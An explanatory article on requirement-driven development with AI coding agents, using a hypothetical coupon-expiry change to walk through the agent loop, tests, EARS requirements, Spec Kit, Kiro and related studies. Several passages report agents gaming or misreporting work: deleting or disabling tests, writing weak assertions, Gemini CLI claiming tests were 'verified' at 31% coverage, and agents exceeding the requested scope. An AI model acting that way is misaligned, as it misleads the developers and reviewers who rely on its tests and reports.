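# Requirement-driven development with AI coding agents: how tests steer the work and where this fails

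## How a coding agent works with requirements and tests

In requirement-driven development, people write down what a change must do before coding starts, then use checks derived from that text to decide whether to accept the change. A requirement is a checkable statement of what the software must do. A specification, or spec, is the document that holds the requirements for a change or a system. Since 2025, a growing share of the code has come from coding agents. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon et al., 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools and works towards a given goal. The tools let it read and edit files, run commands and see the results.

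Coding agents have spread quickly. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for traces of agents, such as configuration files and co-author lines. They estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of the projects had adopted an agent by 21 February 2026. Developers can switch some of these traces off, so the search misses some agent use. Developers also differ in how much they delegate. Some approve every action, while others hand over a bug report and get back a finished pull request, a proposed change that is reviewed before it joins the main code.

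In a hypothetical online shop, a function called `apply_coupon` takes an order total in cents and a coupon code and returns the discounted total. The code SPRING10 takes 10% off, so a total of 5000 becomes 4500. Coupons currently never expire, and the owner wants to give them an expiry date.

### One pass through the loop

A language model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns some of that text into actions. Suppose the shop's developer types a request to make expired coupons worthless. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools in a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model then replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, as Bolin (2026) explains for OpenAI's agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Here the model would probably first request a search of the project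 for `apply_coupon`. The harness runs the search (after asking the developer for permission, if the settings require it), appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model may next request to read the file that the search found, and later to edit it. The loop ends when the model replies with a message instead of a tool call.

The model keeps no memory between queries, so the harness must resend the history each time, and the prompt grows with each command. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. That can exhaust the context window, the most text the model can process in one query. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its own agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost when the history is summarized.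 A requirement in a file is safer than one in a chat message because the agent can reread the file.

In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a working agent named Ark whose complete loop takes 18 lines of Python. Its model can list files, read a file, search for text, run the project's tests or finish, and it solved 8 of the 10 maintenance tasks that Valente set. The loop contains no condition about test results. A run ends when the model chooses to finish and the harness accepts its patch, or with an error when the number of passes through the loop reaches a fixed limit.

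In a loop like this, the model chooses whether to run the tests and whether to stop while one still fails. Developers can take that choice away. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a command that lets the developer set a condition, such as a number of passing tests. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks the condition and, if it isn't met, sends the agent back to work, up to a maximum number of attempts.

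### What a test checks

An automated test is a short program that runs a piece of the software and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose that the last day of SPRING10 is to be 30 June 2026. A test for the new behaviour, which the developer runs in July, needs three lines:

```python
def test_expired_coupon_gives_no_discount():
    total = apply_coupon(5000, "SPRING10")
    assert total == 5000
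```

The first line names the test, the second calls the function as the shop would, and the third, the assertion, compares the result with the value the requirement specifies. The current code ignores dates and returns 4500, so the test fails. pytest, a testing tool for Python, then prints the failing line and the values behind it. In the smallest example in pytest's *Get Started*, a function returns 4 where the test expects 5, and the report contains the line `assert 4 == 5` with a note on which call produced the 4. The shop's developer would see `assert 4500 == 5000`. The agent receives this text too, as ordinary command output.

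The coupon test is a unit test. It calls one function directly, so a failure points to a small stretch of code. An acceptance test checks a requirement from the user's side. For the shop, it would fill a basket, enter SPRING10 at the checkout on 1 July and check that the customer pays the full price. This test would catch faults that the unit test cannot, such as a checkout page with its own copy of the discount rule. The glossary of *More Agile Testing* describes acceptance tests as defining the business value a feature must deliver, at a higher level than the unit tests that guide code design. Agile Alliance's *Acceptance Test Driven Development (ATDD)* goes further and treats them as a form of requirements.

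A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. Regression tests are mostly old tests. Agile Dictionary uses the term regression testing for acceptance tests that a team reruns in later rounds of work, and old unit tests serve the same purpose. If the shop has a test from last year that checks that a valid coupon takes 10% off, and that test fails after the agent adds the date check, the agent has broken something that nobody asked it to change.

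### From requirement to merge

The table follows the coupon change through the whole pipeline. From the review onwards, much of the automated work moves from the harness to continuous integration (CI). CI is a server that automatically builds and tests every proposed change.

| Step | Human | Agent | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Decides what "expired" means and approves the text | Drafts the text, points out gaps | Loads the text and standing instructions into the prompt |
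| Tests | Checks that the tests match the requirement | Writes the test code, unless the human does | Runs the new tests, which should fail at this stage |
| Implementation | Watches, interrupts or does other work | Reads the code and proposes edits | Applies the edits, within the permissions it has |
| Test run | Usually nothing | Requests the run | Executes the tests and captures the output |
| Failure report | Steps in if the test itself looks wrong | Works out a likely cause from the report | Appends the report to the prompt |
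| Repair | Takes over if the agent gets stuck | Edits the code and requests another run | Repeats the cycle until a stop condition holds |
| Review | Reads the change against the requirement | Revises the change after comments | Passes comments and CI failures to the agent |
| Merge | Approves the change | At most prepares the pull request | Nothing; CI results can block the merge |

Teams divide the work between humans and agents differently. In GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the human describes broadly what to build and why, and the agent expands this into a spec. The human then specifies the technologies, architecture and constraints, and the agent writes a technical plan and breaks the work into small tasks. The human checks the output of each phase before the next one starts. In OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team*, the agent reads a spec, maps it to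 the existing code and points out ambiguities, but people decide priorities and trade-offs.

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports on a team that wrote no code by hand. Early progress was slower than the team expected, and they blamed the agent's environment, which lacked the tools and internal structure the work needed. The engineers' main job became supplying these and breaking large goals into smaller pieces.

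A failed test does not always mean that the code is wrong. Piskala (2026) writes in *Spec-Driven Development* that when code and spec disagree, a team can fix the code, or revise the spec if it was wrong or incomplete. In the shop, a test may require SPRING10 to be rejected on the morning of 30 June, although the owner has promised customers that it will be valid all day. An agent told to make the tests pass would change the code to break that promise. Someone who knows about the promise has to notice the conflict, which is why the human column has an entry even at the failure report.

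The main difficulty with this method is that tests check only some of the behaviour that the requirement describes. The agent works towards passing those tests, because the harness reports failed tests to it but cannot report a failure that no test detects. If the coupon is valid through 30 June and the tests cover only 29 June and 1 July, code that wrongly refuses the coupon on 30 June passes both tests.

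### Where the practice comes from

In test-driven development (TDD), the programmer writes each test before the code that makes it pass. Kent Beck, the programmer who popularised the method, wrote a testing framework for a client in 1994, demonstrated TDD to a colleague in October 1995 and published a book on it in 2002. His *Canon TDD* describes the procedure. The programmer lists the cases that the new behaviour should cover, turns exactly one of them into a runnable test, changes the code until that test and all earlier ones pass, tidies the design if needed, and takes the next case. Beck considers it a mistake to write all the tests at the start, because making the first one pass may change a decision on which the others depend. Workflows in which an agent writes a whole test suite before any code therefore depart from strict TDD, though they share its main aims of keeping existing behaviour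 working and making the new behaviour work as expected.

Beck also lists ways programmers cheat, such as deleting assertions so that a test only appears to pass, or copying the value the code computed into the test as the expected result, which removes the double check. Agents can do something similar to deleting assertions. In *Augmented Coding*, Beck describes building a database component with an agent in 2025 and treating disabled or deleted tests as a warning sign that the agent had gone off track.

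Acceptance-test-driven development also puts tests first, but writes them from the user's point of view. Customers, developers and testers agree on the acceptance tests before anyone builds the feature. According to Agile Alliance, Beck dismissed the idea as impractical in 2003, but it had become accepted practice by 2004, helped by the popularity of a tool called Fit/FitNesse.

The first language models in this history repaired their own code. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had a model write a program, ran unit tests on it, and returned the results to the model until the program passed or the attempts ran out. In one experiment, each problem had three tests. The model saw one and the other two were kept for the final evaluation, so the model still had to judge whether a program that passed the visible test was correct. In *Is Self-Repair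 a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repair with generating new programs from the same model for the same number of attempts. The gains from repair were often modest and sometimes absent. Both groups used models that are now several generations old, on small tasks very different from changing a shop's existing code.

By early 2025 the loop was good enough for people to use it without looking at the code. That February, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this style "vibe coding" in a post that Willison (2025) reprints in full in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. Karpathy described accepting every change unread, pasting error messages back without comment and working around bugs the model could not fix. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Vibe coding already contains a repair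 loop, since the error messages go back to the model, but it has no written requirement to compare the result with.

The objections that year concerned those two omissions. Willison, a software developer, liked vibe coding for low-stakes experiments but would not commit production code unless he could explain exactly what it does. Beck made a similar distinction, using "augmented coding" for work in which the programmer still cares about the code, its complexity and its tests. In September 2025 GitHub released Spec Kit, a set of tools for spec-driven development, the industry's name for having agents work from a written spec. GitHub complained that vibe coding often produces code that looks right but does not quite work.

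Coding agents have improved a great deal since. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote, in a remark that Willison reposted, that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Interest in written specs continued. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Spec Kit Takes Off as Antidote to Piecemeal 'Vibe Coding'* (2026) reported renewed attention to Spec Kit in May, and quoted its lead maintainer, Manfred Riem, comparing the agent to a very capable and very quick intern.

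Even a better model still needs a spec, because the prompt leaves out some of what the model needs to know. GitHub gives the example of "add photo sharing to my app", a request that makes the model guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. The shop owner's request for an expiry date is much smaller, but it also doesn't specify whether a coupon still works on its last day or in which time zone that day ends.

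## Writing the requirement

"Coupons should expire" may be enough for a colleague who knows the shop and can ask about the rest. An agent starts with that sentence and the existing code, so someone has to write the rest down. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 public code repositories to find out what specs contain. The practitioners agreed that a spec must capture what to build. That covers the purpose of the change and the behaviour it should produce, along with acceptance criteria, edge cases, constraints and items that are out of scope. For the coupon, the parts might look like this:

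| Part | What it contains | Coupon spec |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Who needs the change, and why | The owner wants promotions to end on a fixed day without deleting codes by hand |
| Behaviour | What someone can observe the software doing | A coupon gives its discount through its expiry date and none afterwards |
| Constraints | Limits that any solution must respect | Totals stay in whole cents |
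| Edge cases | Unusual inputs and moments | Coupons without a date, purchases around midnight |
| Out of scope | Nearby things the agent should leave alone | Discount rates, the layout of the checkout page |

The last row is easy to omit because people rarely think to list what they don't want. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a pilot in which Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 on 76 pairs of harmless tasks. The agent went beyond the request in 0.0% of runs when the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope, and in 17.1% when they removed only that statement.

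### The EARS sentence pattern

Tests will check the behaviour, so its wording matters most. Kiro, a development environment from Amazon Web Services with a built-in agent, writes requirements in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. Kiro's *Feature Specs* gives the basic pattern as "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]". A tester sets up the condition in the first half and checks for the behaviour in the second. Error conditions use IF and THEN instead of WHEN. For behaviour that a bug fix must not change, Kiro's *Bugfix Specs* adds the phrase SHALL CONTINUE TO, which is just as useful when adding a feature.

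In this form, the owner's request becomes three requirements:

1. WHEN a customer applies a coupon on or before its expiry date, THE SYSTEM SHALL deduct the coupon's discount from the order total.
2. IF a customer applies a coupon after its expiry date, THEN THE SYSTEM SHALL leave the total unchanged and display "This coupon has expired".
3. WHEN a customer applies a coupon that has no expiry date, THE SYSTEM SHALL CONTINUE TO deduct its discount.

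Each requirement leads directly to a check. With SPRING10, a total of 5000 cents becomes 4500 on 30 June and stays 5000 on 1 July. The third requirement protects the shop's older coupons, which an agent could break by treating a missing date as a date in the past.

A requirement can follow the pattern and still be flawed. In Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, AWS sorts requirement bugs into four classes: the wrong level of detail, ambiguity, inconsistency and incompleteness. "The system shall support coupon expiry" is too vague to test, while "the system shall store the expiry date in a new database column" prescribes a solution without describing anything a customer would notice. Inconsistency is harder to see because each requirement can look reasonable alone. In one of AWS's examples, one rule in a property-management app removes a deleted record and another retains it for audits.

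### Two gaps that the agent would fill

The three coupon requirements are testable and consistent but incomplete, because they don't specify which time zone determines when the day ends. An agent writing Python might well compare the expiry date with `date.today()`, which uses the server's time zone. If the shop is in New York and its server runs on UTC, the new day begins at 8 p.m. local time. Customers would lose the last four hours of a promotion the owner had promised for the whole day. The tests could easily miss this, since an agent that uses UTC in the code will probably use it in the tests too.

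*Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)* (Zhang and Xia, 2026) contains a similar choice in its example, where an agent extends a billing system that gives customers a monthly quota. The acceptance scenarios don't mention a time zone, and the generated code starts each month at midnight UTC. For a customer in another time zone, usage on the last evening of the month can count towards the wrong quota. Zhang and Xia send this function back for a correction, but only to replace some unexplained numbers with named constants.

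The other gap is that "applies a coupon" could mean entering the code or paying with the discount. A customer might enter SPRING10 at 11:50 p.m. on 30 June and pay at 12:10 a.m. If the shop saves the discounted total in the cart, the customer keeps the discount, but if it recalculates at payment, the price rises as they pay. Both behaviours fit the three requirements, so unless the owner decides, the result depends on how someone happened to write the checkout code years ago.

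A model that guesses a missing detail correctly today can also guess differently later. AWS cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that language models fill in missing details without saying so. It also found that underspecified prompts were about twice as likely to give worse results after the model or prompt changed.

An agent can point out both gaps, but only the owner knows what the shop wants. Suppose that the owner answers both questions. The spec then gains two requirements:

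4. THE SYSTEM SHALL treat a coupon's expiry date as ending at midnight in New York.
5. IF a coupon in a cart expires before the customer pays, THEN THE SYSTEM SHALL remove the discount and show the new total before taking payment.

### From request to task list in Spec Kit and Kiro

Spec Kit and Kiro turn a request into a series of text files, each more technical than the one before. Spec Kit adds commands to whichever coding agent the developer already uses, while Kiro guides the user through the phases in its own interface. The table follows the full path in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* and the phases in Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*.

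| Step | Spec Kit | Kiro | Human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground rules | `constitution` records principles for every later step | Optional "steering" files | Supplies the principles |
| Requirements | `specify` drafts `spec.md`; `clarify` asks about unclear points and adds the answers | Drafts `requirements.md` in EARS form | Answers and corrects; in Kiro, also confirms |
| Design | `plan` produces the technical plan | Drafts `design.md` | Chooses technologies, reviews the approach |
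| Quality check | `checklist` lists criteria for a complete and clear spec | Optional analysis, before the design | Ticks items in Spec Kit, answers questions in Kiro |
| Tasks | `tasks` writes `tasks.md`; `analyze` reports conflicts between the files | Drafts `tasks.md` | Reviews the breakdown and corrects the source files |
| Code | `implement` carries out the tasks; `converge` compares the code with the files and adds tasks for anything missing | Runs tasks singly or all together | Starts the run, reviews the result |

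For the coupon, the first file would hold the five requirements. The design would specify where the shop stores the expiry date and which function compares it with the current time. The task list might start with adding the date to the coupon record, then adding the check to `apply_coupon` and the message to the checkout.

The tools place human approval at different points. Kiro generates the design only after the user has confirmed the requirements, and the user is then expected to review the design and the tasks. In Spec Kit, the user moves the work forward by running the next command. The explicit gate comes just before coding, when `implement` looks for unticked boxes in the checklists and, if it finds any, prompts the user to choose whether to proceed. GitHub leaves it to the reviewer to tick the boxes in custom checklists, and `implement` doesn't change them. A reviewer in a hurry can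 still tick every box or answer yes to the prompt.

Both tools also offer a shorter route. Kiro's Quick Spec asks its questions at the start, then generates all three files without stopping for approval. GitHub's path for smaller features skips `clarify`, `checklist` and `analyze`. The coupon change is small enough for that path, but `clarify` is the step most likely to reveal the missing time zone. The draft may still flag it. According to Context7's *Spec Kit*, a mirror of the tool's documentation, `specify` marks up to three ambiguous passages for clarification.

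Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* describes an optional, more systematic check for contradictions, ambiguities, unstated assumptions and missing edge cases across the whole set of requirements. It takes minutes and produces questions with suggested answers. A language model translates each requirement into formal logic several times, and a solver, a program that reasons about logical statements, groups the translations that mean the same thing. If two or three meanings dominate, Kiro prompts the user to choose between them. For example, "applies" in the coupon rule could mean entering the code or paying. The solver also searches for situations where two requirements conflict or none applies.

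AWS acknowledges that the solver can report problems in situations that never occur, because people leave obvious facts out of requirements, such as that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it. Users can also let a language model pick the answers, but then the agent is again guessing what the owner wants.

### How long the spec lasts

After the coupon change goes live, the team has to decide what to do with the spec. Böckeler's *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025) distinguishes three levels. In spec-first work, the team writes a spec, uses it for the task at hand and writes a new one for the next change. In spec-anchored work, the team keeps the spec and edits it whenever the feature changes. In spec-as-source work, people edit only the spec, and the agent generates the code from it.

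Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried three tools in September 2025 and published her findings that October. When she gave Kiro a small bug to fix, it wrote a requirements file with four user stories (short statements of who wants what and why) and 16 acceptance criteria. With Spec Kit, she attempted a medium-sized feature that built on existing code. The tool produced so many repetitive files that she would rather have reviewed code, and she never finished the implementation. The agent had researched the existing classes during planning, but it then ignored the notes that they already existed and generated them again.

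The third tool, the Tessl Framework, was in private beta and the only one exploring spec-as-source. Each spec corresponded to one code file, which carried a do-not-edit comment. Böckeler generated code several times from the same spec and got different results, so she kept making the spec more specific. Spec-as-source reminded her of model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate business software from formal models. In her account, it never caught on for that purpose because it added too much overhead and too many constraints. She feared that spec-as-source could combine that inflexibility with the unpredictability of language models.

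These were one engineer's trials on a few tasks, and the tools and models have changed since. Kiro now has a separate workflow for bugs, and both Kiro and Spec Kit have the shorter routes described above. Better models may also duplicate fewer classes. But Böckeler complained that both tools produced too much for a person to read, and a better model doesn't by itself shorten the files. She still considered writing some form of spec first valuable in many situations, and often did so herself.

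### Updating the spec and the code together

Spec-anchored work needs a routine for keeping the spec and the code consistent. Zhang and Xia describe one called Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD), which Thoughtworks developed for its internal IT teams. The team keeps the prompt that generates the code under version control, alongside the code itself. The prompt follows a template called the REASONS Canvas, whose seven parts are requirements, entities (the things the software deals with, such as coupons and orders), approach, structure, operations, norms and safeguards. The operations part is the most detailed and specifies the names and parameters of individual functions.

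If behaviour changes, the team edits the prompt first and then has the agent update the affected code. If only the internal structure changes, the agent edits the code first, and a sync command then updates the prompt.

Both cases occur in the billing example. A review found that, to keep old bills valid, the system allowed bills that did not name the AI model a customer had used. In the article's scenario, the business side then settles on a default name for those old bills. This changes behaviour, so the rule goes into the prompt before the agent touches the code. Replacing unexplained numbers with named constants changed nothing that a customer could see, so that work started in the code and was synced afterwards. In the shop, letting customers keep a discount for an hour after midnight would start in the prompt, while renaming `apply_coupon` would start in the code.

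If a supposedly structural edit accidentally changes behaviour, the sync step writes that change into the canvas, and the code and canvas then contain the same wrong rule. SPDD includes a command that compares the two, but Zhang and Xia point out that only a human can tell if the canvas still matches what the business wants. They also concede that two developers can write different canvases for the same requirement and that no objective standard for a good canvas exists yet. They put the match between intent and result in the billing example at about 99%, but don't explain how they measured it.

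### How much detail the agent needs

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) tested the effect of a spec's format by writing the same content in five formats. These ranged from plain prose to TypeScript contracts, which declare each component's operations in code without implementing them. The spec described the architecture of a task-management system with seven components and 25 routes, the addresses at which the system accepts requests. Six models each built the system three times from each format, for a total of 90 runs, and a judge model scored the results from 1 to 10.

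On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best and worst formats differed by 0.17 points, compared with 0.92 on GPT-5 and between 0.83 and 2.42 on the four weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash built 33% of the routes from prose and all of them from TypeScript contracts. The small differences in score mean little because there were only three runs per combination and no significance tests. The route counts are more reliable because a program produced them. Today's leading models are stronger than any of the six, so plain prose is probably good enough for them.

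Canedo also removed content, but only in three extra runs, which gave Sonnet the functional requirements without any architecture. Its average score fell from 8.42 to 5.08, though it still built every route and a working demo. Part of the drop was inevitable because the judge scored how well the code followed an architecture Sonnet had never seen. In practice, an agent will deliver the listed functions and choose its own structure for everything else.

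Missing behaviour does far more damage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, played by another model that had the full requirements. It then had to build the software with no further help and pass every acceptance test. For two models, the researchers compared this set-up with a run without questions and a run with the complete requirements from the start:

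| Share of tasks passed | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered between half and two thirds of the loss caused by missing information. The figures in the first column are low partly because the tests call the finished program in a fixed way, and an agent that cannot ask has to guess some of those details. This is less of a problem when changing an existing shop, because the interfaces are already in the code. The simulated client was also more helpful than many real ones, because it was always available and a second model checked each answer before the agent received it.

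The nine models in the main comparison sometimes misunderstood the client's answers, and later explained between 2.8% and 6.4% of the fully disclosed requirements incorrectly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions. Luna failed 25% of the tasks and Flash 29% even with complete requirements, so a good spec does not remove the need to check the code.

More detail can also hurt. Canedo cites an experiment in which Dente and colleagues tested seven models on 80 tasks. When they added architectural constraints but kept the interface description the same, performance fell by 30 percentage points on average. Each constraint is one more thing the agent can get wrong. This fits the Upwork results, because the information added there described what the client wanted, while these constraints restricted how to build it. For the coupon, the time zone belongs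 in the spec, but the name of the function that compares the dates probably doesn't.

Evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) compares repositories by the quality of their specs. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of the commits (saved changes) in the group with the best specs and 20.4% in the group with the worst. Repositories with better specs also tended to have fewer bugs per thousand lines of code, though the correlation was weak (ρ = -0.183). Careful teams may write both better specs and better code, so these figures don't show that the specs prevented bugs.

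### The waterfall objection

In the waterfall method, a team completes the requirements for a whole project, then the design, then the code. The team often finds mistakes in the requirements late, when they are harder to correct. A sequence of requirements, design and tasks looks much the same. Böckeler made a similar objection after her trials, arguing that developers have kept control of software through small, iterative steps and that large up-front specs work against this. For a similar reason, Beck advises against writing all the tests at the start. A waterfall process may also hurt agents' work. In a study by Shafin and colleagues, cited by Canedo, it made groups of agents less accurate for two of three models, although the tasks involved only single classes.

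Defenders reply that the cycle is now very short. GitHub argues that changing course only takes an updated spec and a new plan, and the agent does the rest. An agent can draft a spec in minutes, and in the most widely used tools each spec covers one change, not a whole project. Zhang and Xia's method splits large requirements into stories of one to five days' work. Many teams do seem to keep specs small. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median repository in their sample of public repositories held 19 specs of 673 words each, not counting archived change records. If the owner dislikes how the shop treats expired carts, the team can change requirement 5 and have new code the same day.

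This resolves the worry about late discovery, provided the team works in small changes and looks at the result of each. Two other problems remain, and both get worse as agents produce more text.

Specs may go unread. Most of the tool users whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specs only partially or had other agents review them. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed specs together. In the repositories, 98.3% of the spec files had a single author, and bots had written 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specs. These figures are only weak evidence that specs go unread, since people may have read them without commenting. An unread spec is worse than a short prompt in one respect, because it makes the agent's guesses look like decisions that someone approved. Zhang and Xia split the review into several small checks because, they write,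 people faced with one large document skim it or approve it by default.

Specs also drift from the code. Suppose a customer complains and a developer quickly adds an hour's grace after midnight, directly in the code, while the spec still ends the coupon at midnight. A human colleague might ignore the outdated spec, but an agent that reads it before the next change may "correct" the code by removing the grace period. Urgent fixes are a likely source of drift, since one of the practitioners explained that there is no time for specs when production is down. Zhang and Xia accept this and have the team add the fix to the spec afterwards.

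Implementation detail makes drift more likely. The makers of spec tools mostly advise against including it, but Agarwal and colleagues, who used a model to judge 1,000 documents, estimated that 77.6% of specs contain it. About three quarters of those specs named specific classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions, any of which can change while the behaviour stays the same. The number of specs that are out of date is unknown. In the sample, 81.5% of the spec files had never changed after their first commit, but many were archived records of finished changes, which don't need updating.

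The practitioners mostly described comparing spec and code when they completed a change, and rarely later. Spec Kit's `converge` also runs at that point, so it would not detect a fix someone makes in July without restarting the workflow. A few practitioners avoided the problem by discarding the spec after implementation and recording the design elsewhere, for example in acceptance tests. Such a test might place an order at 12:10 a.m. on 1 July and check for the full price, in which case the grace period would make it fail on the next run.

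## Turning the requirement into tests

The first three coupon requirements each pair a condition with a result, so each can become a short test. The tests must control the date, because a test that reads the real clock gives different results in June and July. Suppose the developer gives `apply_coupon` an optional `now` argument, and the test data contains SPRING10 and WELCOME5, which takes 5% off and has no expiry date.

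```python
NY = ZoneInfo("America/New_York")
LAST_MINUTE = datetime(2026, 6, 30, 23, 59, tzinfo=NY)
MIDNIGHT = datetime(2026, 7, 1, 0, 0, tzinfo=NY)

def test_coupon_works_until_its_last_day_ends():
    assert apply_coupon(5000, "SPRING10", now=LAST_MINUTE) == 4500

def test_expired_coupon_gives_no_discount():
    assert apply_coupon(5000, "SPRING10", now=MIDNIGHT) == 5000

def test_coupon_without_expiry_date_still_works():
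    assert apply_coupon(5000, "WELCOME5", now=MIDNIGHT) == 4750
```

If the function accepts `now` but ignores it, only the middle test fails. The other two pass from the start and are there to stop the agent from breaking coupons that should keep working.

The times used in the tests matter as much as the prices. If the agent's code ends the day at midnight UTC, a test at noon on 30 June still passes, but the last-minute test fails because the code already charges 5000. The last-minute test therefore also covers requirement 4, on the time zone.

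These tests leave part of the spec unchecked. `apply_coupon` returns only a number, so they cannot detect a missing "This coupon has expired" message or a cart that keeps its discount past midnight. Both need acceptance tests that go through the checkout page.

### Assertions that check too little

A test can run the right code at the right moment and still miss the fault:

```python
def test_expired_coupon():
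    total = apply_coupon(5000, "SPRING10", now=MIDNIGHT)
    assert total is not None
```

The old code, in which coupons never expire, returns 4500 here, and the test passes. With `assert total == 5000` as its last line, the test fails. Both versions of the test have the same coverage (the share of the code that tests execute) because they run the same lines of the shop's code.

Weak checks were common in early agent-written tests. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified 86,156 test-file changes that five agents made in public pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025. They counted a change as strong if, for example, it compared a result with a value or checked for a particular error. The other 80.2% had only weaker checks, such as the one above, or none. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because an agent editing an existing test file may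 not need to add an assertion. Among newly created files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

The share of test changes with strong checks also varied by type of task: 18.2% for new features, 25.6% for bug fixes and 24.9% for tasks about testing. Banik and colleagues suggest making verification an explicit goal instead of a by-product of a feature. They had no access to the prompts, so they could not test whether that works.

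*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a second study of the same collection of pull requests, reported much more favourable results. It analysed complete Python test files and rated 85.4% of the agents' assertions as strong, against 88.1% of those written by people. The two studies' results are compatible because this one counted assertions and the other counted changed files. A file without assertions lowers the share of strong files but doesn't affect the share of strong assertions. The agents' tests also covered a wider variety of edge cases, such as zero and empty lists, than people's tests did (a score of 0.62 against 0.32). However, they contained more patterns that can make a test flaky, meaning it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. One such pattern is reading the system clock, which the coupon tests avoid by passing in `now`.

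Even an exact comparison can check too little. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) describes a function that looks up an image by trying three methods in turn, starting with an exact match of the file path. Claude wrote a test to show that the exact match takes priority, but the test data contained only one image, so a later method would find the same one. When Leith disabled the exact match, the test still passed. A second image with a similar path would have exposed the fault.

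### Who writes the tests

A person who writes the tests can draw on knowledge that nobody put in the spec, such as what the owner has promised customers, but this is the slowest option. A quicker one is for the agent to write the test code and a person to check the cases, preferably in plain words. The owner can then confirm, without reading any Python, that a $50.00 order with SPRING10 costs $45.00 at 11:59 p.m. on 30 June. Some systems, such as TDDev, derive acceptance tests from the requirements automatically.

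Whoever writes the tests needs to know what should happen in each edge case. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) describes how a tester without that information may avoid the edge case and miss the bug, or guess the wrong result and reject correct code. In the shop, someone who has not seen requirement 4 might test only at noon, or write a test that ends the coupon at midnight UTC. The study's remedy is to list the rules and write one test for each. This caught bugs that an equally informed tester missed, without rejecting correct code. The study deliberately used a strong model, with 99–100% accuracy, to write those tests, so a weaker one might gain less.

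Recent models are good enough for much of this work. Leith examined tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, mostly unprompted, while building a tool over several weeks. For each test in a sample, he undid the code change that came with it and ran the test again. The test failed, as it should, in 96.6% of cases, compared with 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for Pandas, two large Python projects with mostly human-written tests. The measure is lenient, because undoing a change that added a function makes every test of that function fail. It also relies on the assumption that the finished code is correct. The result therefore shows that Claude's tests catch later regressions about as well as human tests do, but not that Claude understood the requirement.

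Agents can also stop too early. *SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemini CLI, asked to cover as much of a Java class as possible, reported that its tests had been "generated and verified" although they exercised only 31% of the branches, the alternative paths through the code. An automatic supervisor that kept sending the agent back to uncovered code raised branch coverage by 30.9% with Gemini CLI, but by only 5.9% with Claude Code. The title of *TestSuiteBench* (2026) states a similar conclusion, that coding agents struggle to generate strong test suites from specifications.

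### Before or after the code

In TDD, the developer decides what the code should do before seeing what it does. Writing the tests first also helps with an agent, because a model that can see code tends to copy its mistakes into the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write ten solutions to each of at least several hundred small Python problems. They kept the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, except those that failed more than half of the reference tests, since almost any test would catch them. Each model then wrote tests for the same problems. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the wrong solution and passed on the correct one.

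The models detected about 14% of the faults when they wrote the tests after the faulty code in the same conversation, and 25% when they started a new conversation with only the task description. Adding the task description to a prompt that already contained the faulty code made no significant difference. In the shop, an agent that has just written the UTC comparison might set the expected price at 11:59 p.m. to 5000 because its code returns 5000. Beck warns programmers against copying computed values in this way.

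Konstantinou and colleagues tried prompting the models to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check their own tests, but each method still did worse than the task description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more tests when it saw the code and checked its own work (7,789, against 4,374 from the description alone), but it caught fewer faults.

The problems were short functions and most of the models were small, so the size of the effect may differ for a leading model in a large project. All the programs in the experiment were faulty, so the figures do not show how often a wrong program gets a matching wrong test in practice. Even the better method caught only 25% of these faults, but it takes little effort and doesn't strictly depend on the order of work. It used a conversation that didn't include the code, so a team that already has the code can still start a new session, or use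 a second agent, and provide only the spec.

### Whether the agent may change the tests

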